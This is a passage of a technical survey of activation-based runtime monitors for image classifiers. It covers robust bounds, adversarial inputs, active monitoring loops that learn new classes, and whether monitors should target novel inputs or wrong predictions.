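With a ReLU between the layers, the second layer computes a − ReLU(b). The true range is still [0.6, 1.0]. Because b can be positive or negative, a zonotope cannot represent ReLU(b) exactly. The usual approximation replaces ReLU(b) with 0.75·b + 0.0375 and allows an error of up to 0.0375 in either direction. The zonotope then gives a range of [0.55, 1.025], while intervals give [0.4, 1.1].

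An on-off monitor with a threshold of 0.5 can store a 1 if it uses the zonotope's lower bound of 0.55. If it uses the interval's lower bound of 0.4, it must store a dash, even though no permitted change can flip the bit.

*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) reports that bounds become overly conservative when many neurons can cross zero. In a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, the errors grow with each step. The paper's method splits the problem into two cases at zero. In the example, b < 0 means that x1 < x2, which is only possible if both lie between 0.4 and 0.5. The output is then x1 + x2, between 0.8 and 1.0. If b ≥ 0, the output is 2·x2, between 0.6 and 1.0. Together, the two cases give the true range. Each split can double the number of cases, so the method first splits the neurons with the greatest estimated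 influence.

Errors also build up in ordinary deep networks. For a weighted sum, the half-width of the output interval is the sum of the inputs' half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If each neuron has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and all neurons stay active, intervals become ten times as wide at every layer. A tolerance of Δ = 0.01 grows to 0.1 after one layer, 1 after two and 10 after three. A random change of the same size would usually alter each sum by only about 0.01, because positive and negative contributions largely cancel.

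If the recorded values at the third layer run from 0 to 5, the robust box would extend from −10 to 15, and hardly any input would fall outside it. An on-off monitor does even worse. Once the bounds of every neuron enclose its threshold, a single training image produces a pattern of only dashes, so the monitor satisfies the lemma but accepts every input.

### The result on the track

The best ordinary monitor on the track raised false alarms on 0.62% of images and warned at a substantially higher rate about scenes that Cheng had staged, such as darkness, a construction site and ice on the track. The robust construction reduced false alarms to 0.125% and kept the detection rate roughly the same. At ten images per second, with false alarms spread evenly, the time between them would rise from about 16 seconds to 80.

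A robust region always contains the plain one built from the same images at the same layer, so it cannot raise more false alarms or catch more unusual scenes. The experiment could only measure how much false alarms and detections fall, and its result is rough. The percentages fit five false alarms for the plain monitor and one for the robust monitor in a set of 800 images, but they would also fit ten and two in 1,600. Cheng called the evaluation preliminary and gave neither the number of images nor the detection rates. He also did not compare the robust monitor with one that has a simple constant margin.

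Some of his monitors raised no false alarms but rarely warned about anything. Loose bounds are a plausible cause because he computed them with boxes, but he did not test this. He suggested studying how to train networks that are easier to monitor.

More recent monitors tolerate small changes without computing such bounds. The 2026 detector by Yahiaoui and colleagues keeps plain minima and maxima and uses a graded score so that small violations can pass. This takes less computation and works on much larger networks, but it does not guarantee that a slightly changed training image will pass. Tighter verification methods, such as splitting at zero, could improve the robust construction but would require more computation.

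### Misclassified inputs inside the region

Researchers have shown that someone can alter an input so slightly that a person sees no relevant difference but the network gives a wrong answer. The monitor's guarantee covers only inputs outside the accepted region, so it does not protect against these adversarial inputs when they fall inside it.

When a robust monitor uses a single region for all inputs, the lemma guarantees that it accepts every training image altered by at most Δ per pixel, including adversarial ones, whatever the network predicts. A common benchmark limit is 8/255 per pixel, or about 3% of the pixel range. A robust monitor with a tolerance of 4% at the input would therefore accept every alteration of a training image within that limit. The tolerance that prevents false alarms about daylight also lets these adversarial inputs through.

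A monitor with one region per class has a better chance, since it compares the altered input with the training images of the wrongly predicted class. But an alteration that makes the network classify a 0 as a 6 may also produce activations typical of a 6. *AdvScan* (2026), which detects adversarial inputs from a chip's power consumption, includes a test of this kind on a small network. Ordinary zeros strongly activated the neuron for 0, while altered zeros suppressed it and strongly activated the neuron for 6. The altered zeros were easy to tell from ordinary zeros, but a per-class monitor would have to tell them from ordinary sixes, which is harder.

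Enlarging the regions makes this worse. Suppose the input (0.50, 0.48) belongs to class A in the two-neuron network above. Its vector is (0.284, 0.438), and the network predicts B, with a score of 0.454 against 0.438 for A. The plain box for B has a lower bound of 0.30 on v1, so the plain monitor warns, but the robust box has a lower bound of 0.24, so the robust monitor accepts the wrong prediction.

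This also happens with real images. In Cheng and colleagues' 2022 search for empty corners, the altered image of a 1 that the network labelled as a 4 had a vector inside the box. Ruling out such cases near the training data would require both a robust monitor and a proof that the network's prediction stays the same within the tolerance.

### Detection rates on altered images

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) compares four monitors on an MNIST network, using a tool that tunes and evaluates monitors automatically. One monitor uses boxes, and another uses the ranges around the mean that Hashemi and colleagues proposed. The other two are ODIN and the energy detector, which combines all outputs of the last layer into one score. The table shows how often each monitor warned.

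| Monitor | Ordinary digits | Changed brightness | Added noise | Adversarial digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 9% | 8% | 9% | 16% |
| Ranges around the mean | 29% | 38% | 29% | 76% |
| ODIN | 17% | 17% | 19% | 13% |
| Energy | 3% | 2% | 8% | 63% |

The box monitor warned about adversarial digits less than twice as often as about ordinary ones. This low rate may be due more to the monitor's settings than to the method. The tool chose the settings by random search to detect CIFAR-10 photographs, but the resulting box monitor detected none. When the researchers tuned the monitors to detect Japanese characters instead, the box monitor did better than the other three on most noisy and distorted digits.

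The brightness column shows a disagreement about what a monitor should do. Azeem and colleagues count a warning about a brightness change as correct, whereas Cheng's robust construction is designed to prevent such warnings. Which view is right depends on whether the network still answers correctly, so tests should also report the network's accuracy on the changed images.

The same experiments show that some detectors are sensitive to tiny numerical differences. Activations computed on a GPU and a CPU differed by up to one millionth, which was enough to change the estimated covariance of the neurons used by the Mahalanobis method. On adversarial digits, one version of this method had an AUROC of 88% on the GPU and 62% on the CPU.

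A larger benchmark by Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors that work with an already trained network. Several use hidden-layer activations, but none uses boxes or on-off patterns. The table shows the AUROC of five of the detectors on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, for four standard attacks. The relative Mahalanobis method adjusts the ordinary Mahalanobis distance for how unusual an input is regardless of class.

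| Attack | Images misclassified after the attack | Softmax | Energy | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.97% | 4.08% | 0.12% | 55.74% | 99.95% | 95.23% |
| Masked PGD | 98.48% | 22.21% | 10.64% | 48.40% | 89.98% | 50.99% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 60.76% | 63.79% | 58.09% | 49.18% | 65.11% |
| FGSM | 93.33% | 70.45% | 74.42% | 68.43% | 52.93% | 73.33% |

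The energy detector scored almost every image altered with PGD as more normal than an ordinary photograph, so no threshold would help. The Mahalanobis method separated the PGD images almost perfectly but did no better than chance on images altered with DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, however, its AUROC for PGD was only 84.48%. Lorenz and colleagues judged the performance of all 16 detectors inadequate.

Boxes might cope better with altered images that look too normal, because they limit each neuron's activation from above as well as below. Only a test on the same images could show whether this helps.

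### Proposed defences

Some defences also record the network's mistakes. Wu and colleagues keep a second set of boxes for each class, built from training inputs that the network wrongly assigned to it. In their example, the correctly classified vectors of one class form two groups, enclosed by the boxes [0.078, 0.222] × [0.062, 0.162] and [0.69, 0.79] × [0.61, 0.71]. Two wrongly classified inputs form a third box between them, [0.289, 0.389] × [0.281, 0.381]. A new vector in the third box resembles a known mistake. But accurate networks make few mistakes on their training data. A traffic-sign network with 99.98% training accuracy would misclassify only about eight training images across all 43 signs, and none of them would be adversarial unless engineers had added adversarial images to the training set.

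*AdvCheck* (2023) describes two earlier detectors that use more of the network. NIC records which values are normal in every layer and how activations in one layer lead to those in the next, which takes a lot of memory or time. Dense-layer analysis trains a detector on the activations of all fully connected layers, but it needs many adversarial examples and a lot of memory for each attack. *AdvCheck* itself uses gradients at a single layer to reduce this overhead.

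*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) uses a model that links images and text to check which describable features an image appears to have. When a network mistook altered images for trucks, the images differed most clearly from real trucks in features that are irrelevant to trucks but relevant to other classes. A monitor that watches only the neurons that most influence the predicted class, like the 2018 stop-sign monitor, could miss these differences. The feature check had low accuracy for one kind of alteration.

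Lorenz and colleagues survey defences that include training the network or detector on altered images and cleaning the input before classification. Detectors trained this way need extra computation and often extra data, and their published results mostly cover small datasets such as CIFAR-10.

They also propose four levels of testing. The first tests a detector against strong attacks with standard settings, and the second uses networks larger than ResNet-18 and images more realistic than CIFAR-10's. The third requires developers to explain how the detector counters an attack, and the fourth tests it against attackers who know the detector and adapt to it. The researchers' benchmark does not reach the fourth level because its attacks target only the classifier. An attacker who also tried to keep the activations inside the accepted region would be harder to detect.

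## Monitors that learn new classes during use

A fixed monitor can warn correctly about a thousand scooters, but the network still has no class for them. *Open-world machine learning* (2024), a review, describes the usual remedy as a cycle in which a system rejects unknown inputs, discovers new classes among them and adds those classes to the classifier.

In 2021, Lukina and colleagues built such a cycle around an activation monitor, with a person supplying the labels. They published an extended version in 2023.

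### From a warning to a new class

The loop starts with a trained network, its labelled data and a monitor that measures the distance d of an activation vector from the predicted class, in units of the cluster's radius. Each class has a threshold d*, initially 1. The framework runs on a copy of the network and handles each input as follows:

1. The network predicts a class, and the monitor calculates d for that class.
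2. If d is at most d*, the system returns the prediction and takes the next input.
3. If d is larger, the system asks a person for the correct label, showing them the prediction and d.
4. The system adds the labelled input to its dataset.
5. If the label matches the prediction, the warning was a false alarm, and the monitor may need adjusting. If it does not match, the network may need retraining.

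A single answer rarely changes anything. The framework keeps three running statistics and acts when one of them crosses a limit.

| Statistic | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of warnings that were correct | below 90% | move the cluster centres to fit the new data and raise d* |
| Labelled images of a new class | 5% of the average number of training images per class | retrain the network with the new class |
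| Accuracy of the network copy | below 95% of the original network's accuracy | retrain the network on the enlarged dataset |

The second limit is about 300 images for MNIST. For CIFAR-10 the researchers lowered it to 1%, or 50 images.

To add a class, the framework gives a copy of the network a larger output layer and trains the copy on the enlarged dataset. It then rebuilds the monitor from the new activations and sets the new class's initial threshold to 1. Keeping old training data in the dataset reduces catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses the ability to recognize known classes while learning new ones. Lukina and colleagues intend the retrained copy to assist monitoring, not to replace the original classifier.

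A weakness of the accuracy statistic is that the framework tests the copy only on inputs that drew a warning, since nobody labels the others. The monitor flags these inputs because they are unusual, so the copy probably does worse on them than on the whole stream, while the statistic misses its mistakes inside the accepted regions. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023) also notes that engineers cannot measure accuracy on live data directly. Its system uses trust scores instead, after an experiment on how well they correlate with accuracy.

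### Raising a threshold after false alarms

When too many warnings are wrong, a false alarm at distance d changes the threshold of the predicted class to

new d* = d* + (d − d*) · s*/s

Here s* is the number of images the framework needs to learn a class, and s is the number of images of the predicted class collected so far. Without the factor s*/s, the threshold would rise just far enough to accept the input. The factor should reduce the influence of outliers. The table shows its effect for d* = 1, d = 1.5 and s* = 300.

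| Images collected, s | Factor s*/s | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 600 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 6,000 | 0.05 | 1.025 |

With 600 images, the threshold moves halfway towards the false alarm. With 100 images, it overshoots and ends at 2.5, although 1.5 would have been enough. With a single image, it would jump to 151, and the monitor would almost never warn about that class again. The factor amplifies outliers when data are scarce, which is when they do the most harm. Capping the factor at 1 would prevent the overshoot.

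The overshoot can occur only if s counts just the images collected in operation. The algorithm adds these to a dataset that already contains the training images. If s includes the training images, it starts at about 6,000 for a known digit, and a new class has at least s* images by the time the network learns it, so the factor stays at or below 1.

If s includes the training images, the threshold rises slowly. On MNIST it would take about 14 false alarms at distance 1.5 to move the threshold from 1 to 1.25. The rule also never lowers a threshold, because every warning has d > d*. A missed novel input would be a reason to lower it, but nobody labels inputs that trigger no warning.

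### Four monitors with the same query budget

Lukina and colleagues ran the loop with their distance monitor, the box monitor, the softmax threshold and the random monitor. The networks were initially trained on about half the classes, so about half the inputs were novel. Each monitor could obtain labels for at most 5% of the dataset, or 10% for EMNIST. The table gives the share of warnings that were correct, averaged over five runs, and the highest number of classes the network learned, including the initial ones.

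| Dataset | Label queries allowed | Distance | Boxes | Softmax | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 classes) | 3,000 | 81%, 10 | 60%, 10 | 71%, 10 | 48%, 6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (10) | 3,000 | 74%, 9 | 54%, 9 | 70%, 10 | 50%, 8 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 2,500 | 75%, 10 | 61%, 10 | 53%, 10 | 41%, 10 |
| GTSRB (43) | 1,960 | 67%, 37 | 70%, 38 | 75%, 34 | 29%, 25 |
| EMNIST (47) | 11,280 | 81%, 42 | 71%, 47 | 69%, 47 | 39%, 47 |

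The distance monitor was the most precise on every dataset except GTSRB, where the softmax threshold was. The researchers explain that traffic signs share many features, so once the monitor knows most signs, a new one can lie close to a known one. But the softmax threshold led to fewer learned signs than the distance monitor or the boxes.

On EMNIST, the distance monitor had the highest precision but learned only 42 classes, while the random monitor learned all 47. The random monitor succeeded because EMNIST has 2,400 training images per class, so flagging 10% of them yields about 240, twice the 120 required. On MNIST, flagging 5% yields about 300 images per digit, exactly the number required, so chance decides whether the network learns a digit. The distance monitor mainly flags inputs far from its record, so it may never collect enough images of an unknown letter that resembles a known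 one.

There is therefore a trade-off between precision and speed of learning. A monitor that warned about every input would learn new classes fastest but would waste half its queries at the start. Lukina and colleagues prefer few false alarms. Their monitor made many queries at first and fewer as it learned more classes, and it made the fewest queries on four of the five datasets. The softmax monitor made more queries over time, probably because the retrained network had lower confidence on its new classes.

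### Accuracy and time after retraining

The table compares the test accuracy of the retrained networks with that of two ordinary networks, and gives the average retraining time on a laptop processor.

| Dataset | Trained on half the classes, tested on those | Trained on all classes | After active monitoring | Retraining the network | Rebuilding the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 99% | 97% | 26 s | 59 s |
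| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 91% | 79% | 19 s | 45 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 79% | 54% | 257 s | 2,477 s |
| GTSRB | 95% | 88% | 87% | 228 s | 194 s |
| EMNIST | 92% | 86% | 71% | 360 s | 347 s |

The first column overstates performance because it excludes novel classes. A network trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes would be right about 42% of the time over all ten. Active monitoring raised this to 54%, still far below the 79% from full training. The large gap is unsurprising, because 50 labelled images are enough to trigger learning a CIFAR-10 class, while the full training set has 5,000 per class.

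One update of the monitor on CIFAR-10 takes about 46 minutes, mostly for a nonlinear version of principal component analysis. At ten images per second, about 27,000 images would pass before the new monitor was ready. Lukina and colleagues argue that the framework can run in real time because the work averages milliseconds per input, but the work is done in blocks rather than spread evenly across inputs.

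In the 2023 version, the researchers also changed the network's training so that the activation vectors of each class lie closer together, which leaves novel inputs less room to go unnoticed. They added the monitor's distance d to the usual classification loss L:

total loss = α · β · d + (1 − α) · L

The factor β puts the two terms on the same scale. The weight α depends on the network's current accuracy a. Above 90% accuracy, α = 1 − 10^(−(a − 0.9)/0.1), which gives 0.9 at 100% accuracy and 0.68 at 95%. At or below 90%, α is zero, and training optimizes only for classification.

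With this loss, the network learned 42 of the 43 traffic signs instead of 37, at the same precision of 67%. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, precision rose by only one percentage point. The gain on traffic signs is somewhat uncertain, because 42 is the highest of seven runs and 37 the highest of five.

### Wrong labels

Adding a vector to a box can widen its bounds but never narrow them, so later correct labels cannot undo the effect of a wrong one. Suppose the box for cars runs from 0.9 to 1.5 for one neuron and from 0 to 0.1 for another. The monitor warns about a scooter with the vector (1.0, 0.8), and someone mistakenly labels it a car. The second range then extends to 0.8, which makes the box eight times as large. The box now also accepts vectors such as (1.4, 0.7), which nobody has labelled.

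Other records limit the damage from a wrong label better. In an on-off monitor with γ = 2 and 40 neurons, a wrong label adds at most 821 patterns, all within two bits of the mislabeled input's pattern. In the distance monitor, the wrong label counts as a false alarm and may raise the threshold for cars, but one mistake has little effect if the factor s*/s is small.

The framework shows the labeller the network's prediction, which may tempt them to confirm it. In the MNIST experiment, the prediction would be wrong in up to 2,430 of the 3,000 queries. If the labeller confirmed 1% of those wrong predictions, up to 24 images would be added to the record of the wrong class.

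Rebuilding a box from stored vectors fixes an error caused by a wrong label only if someone removes that label first. The active monitoring loop keeps the label in the dataset, so the next rebuild uses it again, and retraining may teach it to the network. The mistake is easier to find for boxes than for most models, because only the vectors with the lowest or highest value for some neuron determine the bounds. For a box over 40 neurons, a reviewer needs to check at most about 80 images.

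### Rare novelties and slow answers

The experiments in *Active Monitoring of Neural Networks* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021) used a labeller who always answered correctly and immediately. Lukina and colleagues note that the system can also send queries in batches, which only delays the updates, but that in some fields, such as medical imaging, nobody may be able to supply the correct label. They leave time-critical applications and rare novel inputs for future work.

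Learning new classes from a monitor's warnings is difficult when novel inputs are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of novel inputs and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. If half the inputs are novel, 99% of its warnings are correct, but if only one in 1,000 is novel, that falls to 7%. At the lower rate, collecting 300 images of one new class would require the system to process 375,000 inputs and ask a person about 4,000 of them.

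The rule for raising thresholds makes this worse. Precision would always be below the 90% limit, so every false alarm could raise a threshold. Reaching 90% at the same detection rate would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%. The thresholds would probably rise until the monitor accepted many of the novel inputs it was meant to detect. A limit on the false-alarm rate would avoid this, because that rate does not depend on how common novel inputs are.

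### Later work on updating

Later methods have addressed the missing labels for accepted inputs. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) describes a detector that requests a human label for every input it flags and, with a small probability p, for each input it accepts. With p = 1%, each foreign input found this way represents about 100 accepted foreign inputs. The detector can then estimate how many foreign inputs it accepts and set its threshold to keep their share below a chosen limit. A similar check would provide evidence for lowering a threshold in the active monitoring loop.

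*ASAT* (2025) extends this approach to update the anomaly score as well as the threshold. The guarantee assumes that experts supply the labels and that conditions stay the same. If conditions change, the paper suggests detecting the change and restarting the method.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests monitors that predict when a robot's control model will fail. On all six test suites, monitors that reset themselves after detecting a change did worse than a monitor that never changed, and on one suite the detector reacted a median of 17 episodes late. Continuously updating the monitor's final layer worked better, raising the AUROC on real robot runs by 13 percentage points over the same layer without updates. In simulation the gain was smaller, and two of five comparisons showed no clear gain.

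Retraining the network can also change the activation vector that a given input produces. The active monitoring loop avoids this problem by rebuilding the monitor after each retraining. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) studies the problem for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. It tests whether engineers can predict which probes an update will make unreliable before evaluating them again. Adding features of the probe itself, such as its geometry, improved the predictions most, while adding its original performance figures improved them modestly.

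Engineers can also leave the main network unchanged and retrain only a separate novelty detector. In *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop* (2023), annotators check the novelty detector's decisions before engineers retrain it. Because the object detector is not retrained, it neither forgets known classes nor learns new ones. *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) proposes a method that adds each new class as soon as people have labelled it, without retraining from scratch.

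Testing such systems is harder than testing a fixed monitor, because an input that should trigger a warning now may later belong to a known class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) tests the detector before each learning step, counting the classes learned so far as normal and the next group of classes as foreign. *OpenCIL* (2024) is a benchmark that combines four methods for learning classes incrementally with 15 detectors. The resulting models were often strongly biased towards foreign inputs and recently added classes.

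## Novel inputs and wrong predictions as separate targets

An activation monitor gives the same warning when a network labels a scooter as a car and when it labels a truck as a car, but the two errors call for different responses. The network has no class for scooters, so it needs a new one, which it can learn from labelled examples. It already has a class for trucks, so it needs better training, or the system needs another way to check the prediction. Monitors also warn about some inputs that the network labels correctly, and researchers disagree about which of these warnings count as successes.

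### Four kinds of input

| Input | Example | What a warning achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Known class, right prediction | a car labelled as a car | stops a good prediction |
| Known class, wrong prediction | a truck labelled as a car | prevents an error |
| Novel class | a scooter labelled as a car | prevents an error that the network could not avoid, and may supply an example of a new class |
| Changed conditions, right prediction | a car in fog labelled as a car | stops a good prediction, but may alert engineers to drift |

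If fog leads to a wrong label, a warning prevents an error, just as it does for a misread truck in clear weather.

Suppose a test contains 10,000 images. The monitor warns about 80 of the 8,000 images of known classes that the network labels correctly, 100 of the 400 that it mislabels, 360 of the 600 images of novel objects, and 300 of the 1,000 foggy images that the network labels correctly. The monitor's results depend heavily on which of these 840 warnings the researchers count as correct.

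| Inputs that should draw a warning | Detection rate | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled images of known classes, in a test without novel or foggy images | 25% | 56% |
| Novel classes | 60% | 43% |
| Any image with a wrong label | 46% | 55% |
| Any image unlike the training data | 41% | 79% |

In 2018, Cheng and colleagues counted only errors on known classes as detections. Henzinger and colleagues counted any wrong label, and Azeem and colleagues also counted warnings about changes in brightness. The three groups' detection rates are therefore not comparable, even on the same images.

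One solution is to test each target separately. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compare novel inputs only with correctly classified images of known classes, so flagging ordinary errors does not raise a detector's score. They separately measure how well the detector ranks correct predictions above wrong ones on known classes. In the example, comparing the novel objects with the correctly classified known images gives a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

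### When novel inputs are rare

As in the active monitoring loop, the value of a warning depends on how common novel inputs are. If p is the share of inputs that are novel, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of warnings that are correct is pD / (pD + (1 − p)F). The table applies this formula to 100,000 inputs, with D = 60% and F = 1%.

| Share of novel inputs | Novel inputs caught | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
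|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30,000 | 500 | 98% |
| 10% | 6,000 | 900 | 87% |
| 1% | 600 | 990 | 38% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 999 | 6% |

Tests that withhold half the classes correspond to the top row, while a car that rarely encounters an unknown object is closer to the bottom row. If one input in 1,000 is novel, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.06% for half the warnings to be correct.

Counting errors on known classes raises the share of warnings that prevent an error. Suppose the network mislabels 1% of the known objects in the bottom row and the monitor flags a fifth of those errors. The monitor then gives about 1,250 warnings, of which 60 concern novel objects and 200 concern mislabelled known ones. About 21% of the warnings prevent an error, and more than three quarters of these concern known objects.

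### Errors with ordinary activations

Errors on known classes are hard for an activation monitor to detect because many occur near a boundary between classes. An activation vector near the boundary can have ordinary values for every neuron even when the network's scores for the two classes are almost equal.

The earlier network with two watched neurons shows the difference. It gives class A the score v2 and class B the score 1.6·v1. The box for B runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for v1 and from 0.45 to 0.51 for v2. Suppose an input of class A has the vector (0.305, 0.485). The network predicts B by 0.488 to 0.485, and the box accepts the prediction. But the scores differ by only 0.003, a tenth of the smallest gap for any training input, so a softmax threshold could catch the error.

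A novel input with the vector (0.8, 0.6) has the opposite profile. The network predicts B by 1.28 to 0.60, a gap almost twice the largest for any training input, so the softmax score gives no reason to doubt the prediction. The box rejects the input because both neurons exceed their recorded maxima.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found a similar division when they compared 22 scores on four image collections. Scores computed from softmax probabilities did best at finding errors on known classes, in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. In the convolutional networks, scores based on the geometry of the activations became more competitive as the foreign images became less like the training data. None of the 22 was a box or on-off monitor, so this is indirect evidence about those designs.

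Some errors do have unusual activations. On MNIST, the on-off monitor detected such errors when it had no tolerance, but it missed most of them with a tolerance of two bits.

Activation monitors can also miss novel classes, because training doesn't require a network to learn features that it doesn't need for its own classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The activations for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis method reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

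They also measured how much any detector could reduce this failure. For four ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier directly on the activations of both known and foreign images, which no real monitor could do. Even this classifier could not clearly separate the two groups on the harder collections. The Mahalanobis method improved by more than ten percentage points on average when it used only the most informative principal components, but choosing those components required the foreign images, and the best components for one collection made detection worse on others.

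Boxes and on-off patterns therefore seem best suited to novel objects that produce unusual activations, which excludes some novel objects and many errors.

### Boxes for right and wrong decisions

For their 2021 monitor, Wu and colleagues build two sets of boxes for each class, one around right decisions and one around wrong decisions. When the network predicts a class for a new input, the monitor checks the input against both of that class's sets, which lets it give one of three verdicts.

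| Vector lies in a box of right decisions | Vector lies in a box of wrong decisions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | accept |
| yes | yes | uncertain |
| no | yes | reject |
| no | no | reject |

The monitor can reject an input because it resembles a recorded mistake or because it resembles nothing on record. Its verdict does not show which reason applies, although the monitor has the information to tell them apart.

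In their earlier example, a box of wrong decisions lies between two boxes of right ones. The monitor accepts the vector (0.14, 0.13), which lies in a box of right decisions, and rejects (0.58, 0.56), which lies in no box. It would also reject (0.30, 0.30), which lies in the box of wrong decisions.

Without clustering, a single box around all the right decisions would enclose the box of wrong ones. The monitor would then accept (0.58, 0.56) and give an uncertain verdict for (0.30, 0.30). Many uncertain verdicts are therefore a sign that the boxes are too coarse. If many remain with finer boxes, the network may not separate right decisions from wrong ones at that layer.

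The cell counts used earlier to measure empty space depend on how finely Wu and colleagues divide a class's overall box. They divide each neuron's range into as many intervals as there are recorded vectors, and call the result a box with a resolution. Clustering coverage is the share of cells that the smaller boxes touch. The calculation leaves out neurons that never vary, because their ranges have no width to divide.

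In the example with five vectors, the overall box runs from 0.2 to 1.0 for the second neuron, so its five divisions are each 0.16 wide. One cluster box runs from 0.5 to 1.0 for that neuron, so it touches the second through fifth divisions. It touches only one division of the first neuron, which makes 4 × 1 = 4 cells. The other cluster box touches 3 × 1 = 3 cells, giving the total of seven out of 25 counted earlier. The published formula subtracts the two ends in the wrong order, but the counts in the example are right.

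Multiplying the divisions avoids listing the cells, which would be impossible for a real class, since an MNIST digit with 6,000 vectors and 40 neurons has about 10^151 of them. Overlapping boxes would count some cells twice, so the researchers add up the coverage of all the boxes to get an upper estimate, then subtract the overlaps between pairs of boxes from that sum to get a lower one. On MNIST the two estimates differed by less than 0.1%.

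The main experiment used an MNIST network with a test accuracy of 99.24%. The researchers built a monitor for every combination of ten digits, the last four layers and twelve clustering thresholds, 480 in total. Building the monitors took 2,473 seconds, and testing them on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing took 85 seconds.

The output layer gave the best results on MNIST, although many pictures of clothing fell inside its boxes. When the researchers trained on clothing instead, the fourth layer from the end usually did best, so they concluded that there is not yet a general rule for predicting the best layer.

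Uncertain verdicts were absent in most cases or disappeared with finer clustering, possibly because the network separates right from wrong decisions well. Fine clustering can also remove these verdicts when there are few mistakes, by leaving each mistake alone in a box that accepts only that exact vector. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and the network misclassified only about 144 of its 60,000 training images, or about 14 per digit.

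The scoring of uncertain verdicts also makes the monitor look slightly better than it is. An uncertain verdict on a picture of clothing counts as a miss, but one on a digit lowers neither reported rate, although it would interrupt a real system.

The experiment provides little evidence about errors on known classes. The network mislabelled only about 76 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, so the boxes of wrong decisions had almost no errors to catch. Although Wu and colleagues criticise the 2020 box paper, they also mix novel inputs with wrong predictions, because their count for each class includes known inputs that belong to another class. This mixing hardly affects the MNIST results because the network made so few errors.

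### The dispute over the target

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that runtime monitors should be judged only by whether they stop wrong predictions. They call the inputs that a network gets right its model scope, and the task of finding all other inputs out-of-model-scope detection. They consider out-of-distribution (OOD) detection an unreliable substitute for this task.

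They argue, in part, that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. Their ResNet-34 classifies 93.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When they brighten the images by factors of 2, 3 and 4, accuracy falls to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, with no obvious point at which the images become out of distribution. A detector that rejects every image at factor 2 as out of distribution discards about four correct predictions for each error it stops.

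They also simulated a perfect OOD detector for two networks and 27 foreign test sets, using the known labels to reject every foreign image and accept every image from the original test set. Even when the foreign images showed novel classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors, and it caught a smaller share for altered and adversarial images. All the errors it missed were on ordinary test images.

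This result depends strongly on the mix of inputs. With equal numbers of known and novel images and 93.7% accuracy on the known ones, a perfect novelty detector would catch 94% of errors. With one novel image in 1,000, it would catch only 1.6%, because almost all errors would occur on known classes. Novelty detection is therefore an even weaker general safeguard in ordinary operation than in the experiment.

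The choice of target also changed the ranking of six detectors. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors by a clear margin, but it did not stand out at catching foreign images.

Guérin and colleagues then tested whether to leave misclassified training images out when building the boxes. Doing so raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of warnings that were correct stayed at 68%. Their ResNet-34 misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training images, but a few extreme vectors can stretch a box considerably. In a two-dimensional projection, many of the misclassified images were outliers. However, the projection appears to group images by their true class, whereas a monitor compares an input with the predicted class, and a cat misclassified as a dog may look like an ordinary dog.

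Other researchers adopted or independently proposed the same target. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) recommends rejecting the images that a model gets wrong and keeping those it gets right, whatever their source. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) targets errors when choosing a monitor's threshold.

Engineers who target wrong predictions don't have to define a foreign image, but they still have to decide how many novel, foggy or brightened images to put in the test. The error rate and the share of errors a monitor catches both depend on that choice. Detecting novelty is also useful in itself when people want to add classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, defines the task as rejecting inputs that differ in meaning from the training data, for which the model should make no prediction. A monitor should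 flag such inputs under either target, so the dispute is about ordinary errors and changed conditions.

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to keep both targets. It proves that the best rejection strategy trades off detecting misclassified inputs against separating out-of-distribution inputs from normal ones. A single score cannot represent every such trade-off, so the paper combines two scores.

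Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin and Delmas, now also treat novel inputs and wrong predictions as complementary targets in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). They reserve "OOD monitor" for checks that examine only the input. They class box monitors as error monitors because a monitor that reads activations cannot tell a strange image from an ordinary one that the network has misread.

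They tested this division on a network that locates runways in images taken during landing. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the intended range, another checked four image properties such as brightness, and a third, a box monitor, checked activations in the last layer before the output. The table shows their box monitor results, converted to shares of the wrong and right predictions.

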